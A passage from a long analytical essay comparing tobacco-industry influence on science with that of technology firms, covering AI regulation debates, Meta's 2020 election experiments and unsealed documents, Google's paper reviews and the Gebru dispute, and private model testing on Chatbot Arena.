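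Casper and colleagues also invite readers to guess the source of three similar quotations. One comes from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". Another comes from a letter that members of Congress wrote in 2024 against a California bill on advanced AI, and the third from a 1990 paper against action on climate change. The resemblance does not settle the argument, because people can ask for more evidence in the same words whether plenty exists or very little does. The Surgeon General's report on smoking had been out for a year by 1965. Much of the case that future AI systems could cause catastrophes rests on forecasts, and Casper and colleagues accept that the uncertainties are critical.

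Their opponents make several arguments. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors wrote in 2024 that if policymakers want "highly committal policy", the risks it addresses should meet a high standard of evidence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a disaster from human-level AI, because there are no past cases to check the estimate against. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants regulators to first establish how much risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, said when he vetoed the 2024 bill that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Casado's firm has money at stake, which is a reason to check his argument but doesn't refute it. A regulator would want to know how much risk AI adds, just as OSHA needed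 to know how much of a worker's smoke exposure came from work.

Casper and colleagues complain that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors did not disclose company positions. One was vice-president of AI research at Meta, and the others had co-founded AI or data companies. The authors later added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, without saying which. The complaint is fair, because a policymaker reading a political article would want to know this. But calling the ties "conveniently hidden" implies a motive that nobody has shown, and the other twelve authors made the same argument.

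The two sides disagree less than the tobacco comparison suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. They accept that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce evidence. They list fifteen process rules, including government registration of the most advanced models, published risk assessments, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Bommasani and his co-authors also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, although Casper and colleagues complain that Bommasani's group did not say what regulators should do about these measures.

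The remaining dispute is mainly about the cost of process rules and what they lead to. Casper and colleagues think the cost is small because the largest developers have already promised to do some of the most demanding things on the list. They give no estimate for smaller companies, which have made no such promises. Some critics fear that registration and reporting will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the new information persuaded lawmakers, in which case the laws would be based on evidence.

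The tobacco record supports them on this point. A rule requiring Philip Morris to report its Cologne experiments would have given American regulators animal evidence on secondhand smoke years before comparable experiments appeared in journals. The rule would have had to cover research done abroad, but it would not have restricted any product.

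## Meta's studies of its own platforms

Counts of company ties cannot show what a company did within a particular study. There is better evidence of this for Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and has studied both, sometimes with university scientists. Both platforms use machine learning to predict which posts a user is likely to click on, share or comment on, and put those near the top of the feed. Research into how Facebook affects its users is therefore partly research into a working AI system. Scholars have also applied the tobacco comparison more fully to these platforms than to any other use of machine learning.

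### How a platform can influence research

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how a technology company can affect what scientists learn about its products. Most of the methods it describes, such as selective publication, design bias and distraction research, come from the history of the tobacco, asbestos, oil and soft drink industries. Some of the same researchers later counted undeclared company ties in social media papers.

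Platform companies can also influence research by controlling access to data, a method that mattered much less for cigarettes. A platform company holds nearly all the data on its own effects, so it can decide who gets to study them. Meta has closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many researchers relied on, and X has ended affordable access for academics. X told some researchers to delete the data they already had or pay $42,000 a month. Social Science One, an earlier scheme for sharing Facebook data with academics, took almost two years to deliver any. Scholars had written several papers before anyone discovered that the data left out a large share of users.

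Bak-Coleman and colleagues say there is no sign that this fault was deliberate. In discussing another case, they wrongly say that Facebook sued the NYU Ad Observatory, a university project that collected political advertisements from volunteers' browsers. Facebook threatened legal action and later shut down the researchers' accounts.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues offer suggestive evidence of selective publication. Facebook's researchers have published papers linking the platform to comfort in grief, longer life, greater well-being and higher turnout at elections. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that each finding may be true, but together the findings give a one-sided picture. In another paper, Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell substantially after the company banned several important accounts at once. The bans came during a 2020 surge in hate speech that later subsided on other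 platforms too, so some of the fall would probably have happened anyway. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook paper on a failed measure against hate speech. They think the company more likely tried several measures than succeeded with its first, a reasonable guess that only Meta could confirm.

The choice of what to measure can introduce design bias. Twitter, now X, tested whether fact-checking notes written by users could slow the spread of misleading posts, and measured how much engagement fell after a note appeared. Suppose people would share a post 1,000 times without a note, 800 of them before a note could appear, and the note halves the remaining 200. Sharing after the note falls by 50 per cent, but total sharing falls by only 10 per cent. Both figures are correct, but a company that wants to advertise its notes will prefer the 50 per cent figure.

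A company can also bias a study by limiting what data researchers may request. Through the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes transparent research, Meta is providing four laboratories with data on teenage users. A journal reviews their plans in advance and promises to publish whatever they find. But the laboratories cannot request data on which posts the teenagers saw. Meta's own researchers had found that "eating disorder adjacent content" made up 10.5 per cent of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3 per cent for other teenagers. The four laboratories could not detect a pattern like this. Protecting teenagers' privacy is an obvious reason for this restriction, but it still limits what the studies can find.

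### The 2020 election experiments

In 2020 Meta, then called Facebook, and a group of outside academics planned experiments around that year's US presidential election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, both already had ties to Meta. Stroud and Tucker could choose their own team, but only from people who had taken part in Social Science One. This is a loose form of industrial selection, because Meta set the pool from which the two professors chose.

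Meta's employees ran the experiments and co-authored the papers. The academics took no pay from the company and had the final say over the papers' conclusions, but Meta had to approve every experimental design. The company therefore had less control over the writing than the tobacco companies had in the Japanese spousal study. It had more control over design than the Council for Tobacco Research had over its ordinary grants, since a Council grantee could usually run an experiment without the sponsor's equipment.

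The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. A fifth, by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, appeared in *PNAS* in 2024. Four of the five reported experiments on users who had agreed to take part.

| What the researchers changed | Effect on what people saw or did | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted Facebook and Instagram feeds by time for three months, instead of using the ranking program | Less time on the platforms, but more political posts and more from untrustworthy sources | No significant change in polarisation |
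| Removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds for three months | Less political news, including from untrustworthy sources, and less knowledge of the news | No significant change in polarisation |
| Cut posts from like-minded sources on Facebook by about a third for three months | More posts from the other side and less uncivil language | No measurable change |
| Paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the election | Less political participation, mainly online | Close to zero for polarisation, with a possible fall in votes for Donald Trump |

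The other paper examined what 208 million American Facebook users saw. It found that liberals and conservatives read largely separate political news, and that most of the news fact-checkers had rated false circulated among conservatives.

Meta and its academic partners described these results differently. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the results added to research showing little evidence that the platforms' key features alone cause harmful polarisation. The academic leads said that changing the algorithm for a few months was unlikely to change people's political attitudes, a narrower claim and the one the experiments tested.

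The difference matters because most of the participants had used Facebook for years. If the platform slowly makes people more hostile to their opponents, a few weeks away may not undo it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that someone who leaves Facebook still lives among people who use it, which they compare to being a non-smoker in an office full of smokers. An experiment on thousands of users also cannot show how the platform affects politicians and newspapers, because they write for everybody.

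These limits are a kind of design bias, but Meta is hard to blame for them. University researchers who study social media without a company's help also often ask people to take a short break from it, because it would be hard to find many American adults who have never encountered Facebook. The experiments are good evidence about short-term changes in individual users, and the mistake is mostly in using them to settle a larger question.

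### "Independence by permission"

Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the project's independent observer, published his assessment in *Science* alongside the first papers. He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but concluded that the project should not be a model for future work between companies and universities, because the academics had "independence by permission".

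Tobacco sponsors could withdraw their permission once the results arrived, as Eiji Yano discovered when he objected to the paper on Japanese wives. Meta had given up that power, at least formally, but it still had power over what its academic partners could study and what they knew about the platform. The academics could ask only for data they knew existed, and Meta's employees knew far more than the academics did about what the company recorded and what it was changing.

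### Sixty-three temporary measures

While the experiments ran, Meta was also making temporary changes to the platform around the election to curb harmful content, including false claims of voter fraud. Bak-Coleman and colleagues count 63 of these changes and compare this to fitting factories with air filters only while someone measures the pollution.

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed one of the experiments, in which Andrew Guess and colleagues had sorted some people's feeds by time and left a comparison group with Facebook's usual ranking algorithm. They found that the emergency measures had reduced the amount of misinformation in the comparison group's feeds. Without knowing this, a reader could conclude that Facebook's usual algorithm protects people from misinformation, because the comparison group saw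 fewer posts from untrustworthy sources than the people whose feeds were sorted by time.

Some invented figures show the problem. Measures that push doubtful posts down the ranking have no effect on a feed that ignores the ranking.

| Untrustworthy posts per 100 (invented figures) | Feed ranked by the program | Feed sorted by time | What the ranking program seems to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the emergency measures | 6 | 9 | Cuts untrustworthy posts by a third |
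| Without them | 10 | 9 | Adds slightly to them |

An experimenter who saw only the first row would attribute the effects of a temporary fix to the ordinary algorithm. The random assignment would still be sound, and the result would be correct for the weeks of the experiment, but it would not apply to Facebook the rest of the time.

Guess and his co-authors stood by their findings. The criticism weakens their main result, that switching feeds did not change political attitudes, less than it may seem to. In the invented example, the two feeds differ less without the emergency measures than with them, so one would expect switching to have even less effect. The reanalysis mainly undermines the idea that the normal algorithm reduces misinformation. It has little bearing on the experiment in which people left the platforms, because that had largely finished before the changes that Bagchi and colleagues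 examined.

In November 2020, Meta announced that it was taking temporary steps to limit the spread of false claims about the election, and newspapers reported it, so Bak-Coleman and colleagues go too far in calling the measures secret. Reviewers could learn from the announcement that some posts would rank lower, but not how many changes Meta had made or how they affected the comparison group. Bak-Coleman and colleagues complain that the journal's editors and reviewers therefore could not take the effects into account.

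The project's members had pointed to preregistration as an assurance that they "didn't hide any of the results". Preregistering a study means publishing its hypotheses and planned analyses beforehand, so that others can see any later change. One of the election papers disclosed about three dozen departures from its plan. But preregistration commits only the researchers, so it did nothing to stop Meta from changing the product during the experiment. A chemist testing cigarettes would not normally have to worry that the manufacturer was changing them during the test.

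An experiment that does not need the company's permission would avoid some of these problems. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers during the 2024 election campaign. Showing people more or less content hostile to the other party shifted their feelings towards that party by about two points on a 100-point scale in ten days. This shows that changing a feed can slightly affect attitudes in a short time, but it does not replicate Meta's experiments, because it studied another platform in another year and targeted hostile posts directly.

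### The threshold for an effect on Trump votes

The experiment on leaving Facebook produced the most disputed number. People who stayed away for six weeks reported fewer votes for Trump, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues put the reduction at 2.6 per cent. The *p*-value was 0.015, below the 0.05 threshold that researchers usually use for significance. If leaving Facebook had no effect on votes, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 1.5 per cent of the time.

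Allcott and his co-authors had tested many outcomes, though, and running enough tests will produce a statistically significant result by chance. With 20 independent tests of effects that do not exist, the probability of at least one *p*-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. A common correction is to rank the *p*-values from smallest to largest and multiply each by the number of tests divided by its rank. If the smallest of five *p*-values were 0.015, it would become 0.075.

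The corrected figure is called a *q*-value, and for the Trump result it was 0.076. Roughly speaking, someone who accepted every result at least this strong should expect 7.6 per cent of them to be false alarms. The researchers had set their limit at 5 per cent, so they reported the effect as not significant.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that Meta's researchers had used looser standards when they looked for benefits. An internal study of well-being used a significance threshold of 0.1, and studies reporting that Facebook raised voter turnout used the usual 0.05 without the stricter correction.

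| Standard | Where researchers used it | Would the Trump result count? |
|---|---|---|
| *p* below 0.1 | Benefits to well-being | Yes (0.015) |
| *p* below 0.05 | Benefits to turnout | Yes (0.015) |
| *q* below 0.05 | Possible harms in the 2020 election | No (0.076) |

They are right that the same number would have counted as an effect in the earlier papers. But this is weak evidence that anyone chose the standards to suit the company. Different teams wrote the papers over more than a decade, during which social scientists became much more worried about false positives. The election researchers also chose their threshold before they had the result, whereas in Project MIX, Philip Morris changed its measure after learning that additives increased the particulate. Allcott and his co-authors also mentioned the possible fall in Trump votes in their abstract.

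Showing a double standard would require collecting all of Meta's papers and comparing the thresholds used for benefits and for harms. Bak-Coleman and colleagues offer a few examples, which they may have noticed because they fit the pattern.

A difference of 2.6 per cent with a *p*-value of 0.015 implies a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.5 to 4.7 per cent before any correction. The effect could therefore be very small or large enough to decide a close election. Whichever significance threshold is better, "not significant" does not mean that Facebook had no effect on votes.

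### Lawyers and research on teenagers

Internal documents could show why Meta approved some designs and not others, which the published papers cannot. A few internal documents on a different subject, teenagers' mental health, became public in October 2026 through a federal lawsuit in California. In that litigation, many plaintiffs accuse Meta and other companies of making products that are addictive and harmful to minors.

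In August 2026, lawyers for 29 states accused Meta of covering up internal research that showed Instagram was addictive for teenagers (Kerr, 2026, *Meta accused of covering up research on teen social media addiction*). Eight days after that report, the states announced a settlement. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) gives the number of states as 47, while Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* gives it as 29, presumably because only 29 were in the federal trial. Other plaintiffs continued with their cases.

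They also kept asking for documents that Meta was withholding as privileged. In September a judge ordered the company to review its claims of privilege over 300 documents. According to Law360's *Meta Celebrates 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*, the plaintiffs' lawyers had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and gave the example of Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege.

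*What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes several of the documents that came out the next month. O'Connor co-wrote the 2025 framework and reads the documents as confirming it, so her quotations are better evidence than her commentary, though she also chose which passages to quote.

The most detailed exchange concerns the Youth Social Emotional Trends Study, which Meta's researchers were running with the University of Chicago and wanted to use to follow young people over a long period. A researcher complained that the legal department was trying to "block or redesign" the study. One researcher then asked, "If the study only included questions about social support/positive outcomes would legal approve?" Others asked whether more positive questions would help, whether the lawyers would refuse every long-term study, and whether a study could go ahead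 if it was not specifically about Facebook and Instagram.

A survey about social support cannot detect loneliness unless it includes questions about loneliness, and a short study will miss a slow decline. This is a clear example of lawyers creating pressure towards design bias. The researchers seem to have wanted the original study, and some of their questions read as exasperated. Sheldon Sommers had been in a similar position in 1978, when lawyers advised the Council for Tobacco Research against a nicotine study.

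Lawyers have an innocent reason to be cautious, since plaintiffs can quote a company's own records of harm, but the effect on the research is just as bad. If lawyers discourage every study that might find harm, the company can later say truthfully that it has no evidence of harm.

A second group of documents concerns a possible review of social media and young people's mental health by the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. Meta's staff hoped to "get credit" for proposing the review and to "greatly shape the nature of the questions they will explore". O'Connor (2026), in *It’s now official, tech is the new tobacco*, adds that if staff could not influence the Academies enough, their alternative was to work with another group and "ensure product feature evaluations are excluded".

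It is normal for a company that proposes a review to want credit and to have ideas about its questions. The plan to exclude product features is harder to defend, because Meta could change those features, including the ranking program, if a review found them harmful. The passages O'Connor quotes describe what the staff wanted, but do not show that the Academies agreed to any of it.

Her third example is weaker. Meta's staff compared survey questions and preferred to ask whether the company and parents had "aligned interests" over teenagers' mental health. They disliked a question about how effective Meta was at solving the problems on its platforms, because it involved a "presumption of something wrong". A careful independent researcher might fairly make the same objection. But the staff also knew that the company's messages could change people's answers to the question they preferred, which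 made that question more useful for public relations than for science.

Meta had faced a similar accusation the year before. Four of its staff gave Congress documents to support their claims that the company had deleted evidence of risks to children using its virtual-reality headsets and that lawyers had advised researchers not to collect such data. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues report.

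### The plan to discredit Jonathan Haidt

Newspapers gave the most attention to notes from a meeting about Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist at New York University. His book *The Anxious Generation* blames smartphones and social media for a decline in teenagers' mental health, and he supports banning social media for children under 16. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that Meta set an internal goal to "get the academic community to disavow" and "turn against" him.

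According to Auerbach (2026), in *Meta's Jonathan Haidt 'smear campaign' is Big Tech overreach*, Curtiss Cobb, then a vice-president of research at Meta, appears to have asked in a meeting how to make academics disavow Haidt, and to have suggested that since Meta could not co-opt them, it should find a way to "enrage" them. Auerbach points out that the people in the meeting were from a research team and not the company's top leaders. Cobb has a doctorate in sociology and has published research, so he would have known how academics might react to being used.

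Someone at the meeting also hoped to get "Gellman" to write a "take-down piece". This presumably meant Andrew Gelman, a Columbia University statistician who often criticises weak research. According to *Meta Executives Met to ‘Get the Academic Community to Disavow’ Jonathan Haidt* (Heer, 2026), Gelman wrote that he had "never been contacted by anyone at Facebook or Meta" about Haidt. He also said that Facebook had never hired him to attack Haidt, and called the plan "absolutely horrible".

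Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, had criticised Haidt's book on scientific grounds. After an article in the London *Times*, she felt she had to deny that Meta had paid her, and wrote that she had "never been approached by Meta to shape what I say publicly". Heer found no direct reference to her in the notes, and observed that the *Times* had not claimed she was paid but had made her criticism look suspicious by discussing it alongside the notes.

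The statements by Gelman and Odgers are strong evidence that Meta did not recruit either of them, and they fit the wording of the notes, in which staff were still wondering what to do. The statements cannot show whether Meta approached anyone else. But many academics disagreed with Haidt before the notes became public, and Meta did not need to create that disagreement. R. A. Fisher likewise had his own reasons for doubting that smoking caused cancer.

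boyd (2026), in *No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt*, describes the cost of such suspicions to researchers. danah boyd, who has studied teenagers' use of technology for many years, has worked for technology companies, though never for Meta, which she calls "unethical to the core". She thinks that technology does not explain most of the problems of struggling teenagers. By her account, representatives of the National Academies told her that she could not even speak to their committee members, because Haidt had said she was a corporate shill. She also says that when she helped to review research on online safety as a graduate student, a state attorney general disliked the findings and told her to find different data.

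These are boyd's recollections, and Haidt and the politician may remember the events differently. But the recollections point to a risk in the tobacco comparison. If people ignore any researcher with a past company tie, they will miss some honest criticism, and a company's opponents can use accusations of industry ties as freely as the company can use its grants.

### The Meta record beside the tobacco archive

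In her post on the documents, O'Connor calls technology "the new tobacco". She acknowledges that academics who work with the companies have called her group's research polemical and say that technology products are not harmful in the way cigarettes are. The unsealed documents do not refute the second objection, because a company could try to bias research on a harmless product or fear a result that is false.

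The public material on Meta, including the files that former employee Frances Haugen leaked in 2021, is still very small compared with the millions of items in the tobacco archive. It is closer in size to the leak that Glantz received in 1994. The plaintiffs are still trying to obtain thousands more documents.

The recent documents are also unrepresentative. Many became public because Meta had claimed privilege over them and a court made the company reconsider. Those documents almost necessarily involve lawyers, so they cannot show how often lawyers interfered with Meta's research in general. Hundreds of other studies may have gone ahead without any legal interference. The plaintiffs' lawyers also had reason to present the worst examples, and commentators quoted the most striking lines from those. Lawyers and commentators selected from the tobacco documents in a similar way, but historians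 can now search the rest of that archive for context, which no one outside the lawsuit can do for Meta.

People write more frankly when they expect nobody else to read what they write. O'Connor thinks Meta's staff would have been more careful if they had not believed that copying in a lawyer protected their messages from disclosure. Researchers got some of these once-privileged Meta documents within a few years of the events, while most of the tobacco documents took decades to emerge.

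The documents are good evidence that some of Meta's staff intended to influence which questions scientists asked, but much weaker evidence of what the company did. The tobacco record often contains both the plan and the result, as with the Japanese spousal study and the Cologne experiments. A judge also issued findings about the tobacco companies after a trial, whereas the states' case against Meta ended in a settlement.

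For Meta, the evidence of the company's intentions and the published research come from different cases. The 2020 election studies have published papers, preregistered plans and an observer's report, but none of the unsealed messages that O'Connor quotes is about them. The messages about teenagers include candid discussion of what to avoid, but no finished study that anyone could reanalyse. Using those messages to explain the election studies would mean assuming that the people who approved the election experiments thought like the lawyers who resisted the research on teenagers. They may have, but showing this would require the correspondence about the election studies' designs, especially any designs that Meta rejected.

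## How AI companies decide which results are published

Google employees described the company's review process to reporters and shared some of the emails and drafts. So outsiders can compare what the reviewers wanted with what the scientists published, at least for a few papers from 2020, which they can't do for Meta.

### Google's "sensitive topics" review

Google already checked its scientists' papers before publication, partly to protect trade secrets. In 2020 it added another check for "sensitive topics", according to Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before studying subjects such as face analysis or sorting people by race, gender or politics. The sensitive topics also included China, the oil industry, self-driving vehicles, programs that recommend content,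 and bias in Google's own services.

Google's reviewers asked researchers not to cast the company's technology in a negative light in at least three papers. One paper was about recommendation programs like YouTube's. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they should not hide from the real challenges. In a draft that Reuters saw, the researchers had raised concerns about disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. In the published version, they wrote that the programs can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content", and they removed every mention of Google's products. Both statements can be true, since a recommendation program can have either effect, but they give readers opposite impressions.

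In a second paper, researchers softened a passage about Google Translate's mistakes. They still wrote that they had used the tool and had to "review and fix inaccurate translations", so a careful reader could work out what had happened.

In the third paper, researchers showed that language models can reproduce private and copyrighted text from their training data, including a page of a Harry Potter book. One of them, Nicholas Carlini, later emailed hundreds of colleagues about the "deeply insidious" edits that company lawyers had required. By his account, reported in Reuters' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*, the lawyers changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". He said they also made the researchers delete references to Google's technology and the finding about copyrighted text.

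Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the tone. It said it did not object to the paper's topic, but had edited the paper thoroughly because it used some legal terms inaccurately. That is a plausible reason to remove "breach", another word on Carlini's list, but not "concerns", which has no special legal meaning. Most of the changes affected framing, and the authors could still publish their main finding about private data. Deleting the copyright finding is more serious because it removed a result.

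In February 2021 Jeff Dean, who ran Google's research division, told staff that the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing". Google promised clearer rules by midyear and said most papers would need no extra vetting.

### The paper that ended Timnit Gebru's employment

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team. In 2020 she and several co-authors, some of them outside Google, wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the text-generating programs that now power chatbots. They warned that training the models uses a lot of energy, that the training text is too vast to check for bias, and that people can mistake fluent output for understanding. They also thought large models were drawing researchers away from better approaches. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) points out that Google's search engine already relied on one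 of these models.

Dean and Gebru gave different accounts in emails to colleagues, which appear in full in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Dean wrote that the authors had shared the paper with a day's notice instead of the required two weeks and submitted it to a conference without waiting for comments. He said reviewers then judged it below Google's standard because it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased.

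Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy teams about the paper before writing it and waited two months for their comments. She had also sent it to more than 30 researchers. Then a senior manager called her to a meeting and told her to retract it by the following week. Her own manager later offered to read her the criticisms from a "privileged and confidential" document, but she was not allowed to know who had written them.

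Both accounts of the timing may be true if Gebru gave an early informal warning and a late formal notice. Dean's complaint about quality is harder to accept as the whole explanation. MIT Technology Review obtained the draft from the linguist Emily Bender, an outside co-author, and counted 128 references. The authors did discuss some work on smaller models and on measuring bias, but argued that it was not enough. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review".

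Dean said Google wanted its internal review to rival a journal's. But a journal normally sends authors its referees' reports and considers their replies, and the conference was going to referee the paper anyway.

Gebru told Google that she would leave on an agreed date unless it met several conditions, including telling her who had reviewed the paper. Dean said the company had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said it had fired her. Google also reportedly objected to an email she had sent colleagues criticising its treatment of women and Black staff. Bloomberg later reported that Dean had apologised for how he had handled her departure.

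According to *Timnit Gebru's ouster shows how Big Tech dominates AI ethics* (Schwab, 2021), Google wanted Gebru and her co-authors either to retract their paper or to remove the names of Google employees. If so, Google was willing to let the arguments appear without its name attached. It could hardly have stopped them altogether, because Bender, one of the co-authors, worked for a university and had her own copy. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Google fired Gebru for refusing to retract "published work", but the paper had only been submitted at that point.

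### Tighter rules at DeepMind and departures from OpenAI

In 2023 Google merged two research groups into Google DeepMind, now its main AI laboratory. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had toughened its internal review and was delaying some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI by six months (recounted in Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One told the newspaper that they could not imagine DeepMind releasing the transformer papers now (quoted in Slashdot, 2025, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*). Google's researchers had published the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, in 2017, and competitors built their own products on it.

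Researchers also told the Financial Times that DeepMind had held back work in which Google's models performed worse than others, but also research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed.

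Scientists who dislike such rules can leave, which puts some limit on how strict the rules can be. In 2023 DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 only about two, according to figures from the data company Zeki that Nolan cites. Zeki's founder thinks the publication rules may have contributed. Higher pay elsewhere, low morale and the prospect of valuable shares in other companies probably contributed too. Of those who left in the latest year, 60 per cent went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, where an employer still has a say in what they publish.

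OpenAI faced a similar complaint in December 2025, when WIRED reported that at least two members of the company's economic research team had left, partly because OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms. One was Tom Cunningham, who had co-authored research on how people use ChatGPT, according to his staff profile at METR, the AI testing organisation he joined. He told colleagues that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and advocacy for OpenAI. The company said that the team studied AI's disruptive effects as well as its benefits. WIRED's sources were mostly anonymous, and nobody has released a paper that OpenAI blocked, so there is evidence of a disagreement inside the company but not yet that it withheld a particular result.

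### Secrecy and unwelcome findings

A company can have good reasons to delay a paper. Competitors could copy a new training method, and criminals could exploit a security flaw before anyone fixes it. These reasons apply whether or not the results make the company look good. Holding back a valuable technique for six months is ordinary commercial secrecy, although it still slows other scientists down.

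Withholding a comparison in which Google's model does badly is harder to justify. Once the model is on sale, competitors can run the comparison themselves, so secrecy mainly protects the model's reputation. Changing "concerns" to "considerations" does not protect a trade secret either. But a demonstration that a chatbot leaks private data embarrasses its maker and also shows attackers what to try, so a company could have both reasons for withholding it. DeepMind was also reluctant to publish OpenAI's weaknesses, which a company that cared only about looking good would have wanted to publicize.

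The comparison between Google and tobacco companies comes from academics. The reporters who covered these disputes did not make it, and neither did Gebru or Dean in their emails. Abdalla and Abdalla liken the instruction about a positive tone to the way lawyers and publicists steered tobacco research, without claiming to prove intent. Bak-Coleman and colleagues go further and cite the Gebru case, with leaks from Meta, as evidence that technology companies "routinely detect harm and choose not to disclose". A few leaks can show that this happens, but showing that it is routine would require counting the results that companies did not publish.

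### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Researchers have made such a count for one kind of result, the scores of AI models on a public leaderboard called Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operators convert the votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of ranking players from match results. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64 per cent of their contests. The press and the AI industry follow the rankings closely.

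Companies can also enter unreleased models under anonymous labels. They see the scores privately and can then withdraw a model or choose not to release it. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tried to count these private entries. They collected about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 and identified each model's maker from its answers about its own identity. Models sometimes name the wrong maker, but the operators did not dispute the main count in their reply.

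Singh and colleagues traced ten private models to Google and 27 to Meta in the run-up to its release of Llama 4. They found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images, but none from university laboratories. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard. The operators' own totals confirm that private testing was common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 tests of unreleased models and more than 400 public models.

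### Why the best of many equal models scores too high

A company that tests many versions and releases the one with the highest score will tend to get a score that is too high, even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose each version has a true score of 1200, but luck in the voting gives it either 1190 or 1210, with equal probability. A single version will score 1200 on average. With two versions, the higher score is 1190 only if both are unlucky, which happens a quarter of the time, so the higher score averages ¼ × 1190 + ¾ × 1210 = 1205. With three versions, it averages 1207.5.

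Real errors follow a bell curve, so the best score keeps rising as a company tests more versions. The table gives the average excess for two sizes of error, assuming all the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues' own test models had margins of error of about 21 points either way, which corresponds to a standard error of about 11.

| Equal versions tested | Excess of the best score if the standard error is 11 points | Excess if it is 5 points |
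|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 13 | 6 |
| 10 | 17 | 8 |
| 27 | 22 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 11 |

Users would hardly notice a 22-point difference, because the higher-scoring model should win only about 53 per cent of the time. But leaderboard scores are close together, so a few points can change a model's rank. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

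Some of that second gap may reflect real differences in quality. If 27 versions varied as much in true quality as in luck, with a standard deviation of 11 points for each, the best score would be about 31 points above the average, half from better quality and half from luck. A company that chooses its best version this way gives users a better model but exaggerates the improvement.

Singh and colleagues estimated larger effects in their simulations but reported them inconsistently. In one place they gave a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, and in another a gain of about 50 points from twenty.

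### The operators' reply

LMArena pointed out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of the simulated gain depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes came in. This agrees with the last row of the table for a standard error of 5. LMArena was therefore right to reject 100 points as an estimate of the effect of luck, though an advantage of 10 or 20 points can still move a model up several places.

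They also objected that the margins of error for the two identical models overlapped, so the gap between their scores was only noise. That is true, but it does not answer the criticism, because a company that keeps the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

The argument that new votes remove the bias is better. If a lucky score is based on 2,000 votes and the model then gets another 2,000, the combined score will on average be only half as far above the model's true score. But LMArena had been publishing the scores of privately tested models once they had 2,000 votes, including votes from testing. A score could therefore be most inflated when the model came out, which is when journalists and customers were most likely to look.

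The operators defended the fairness of their testing policy, saying that they had published it in March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many versions as the system could handle. They had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself in 2025. They also promised to say explicitly that developers could test several versions, which suggests that the earlier policy had not made this clear.

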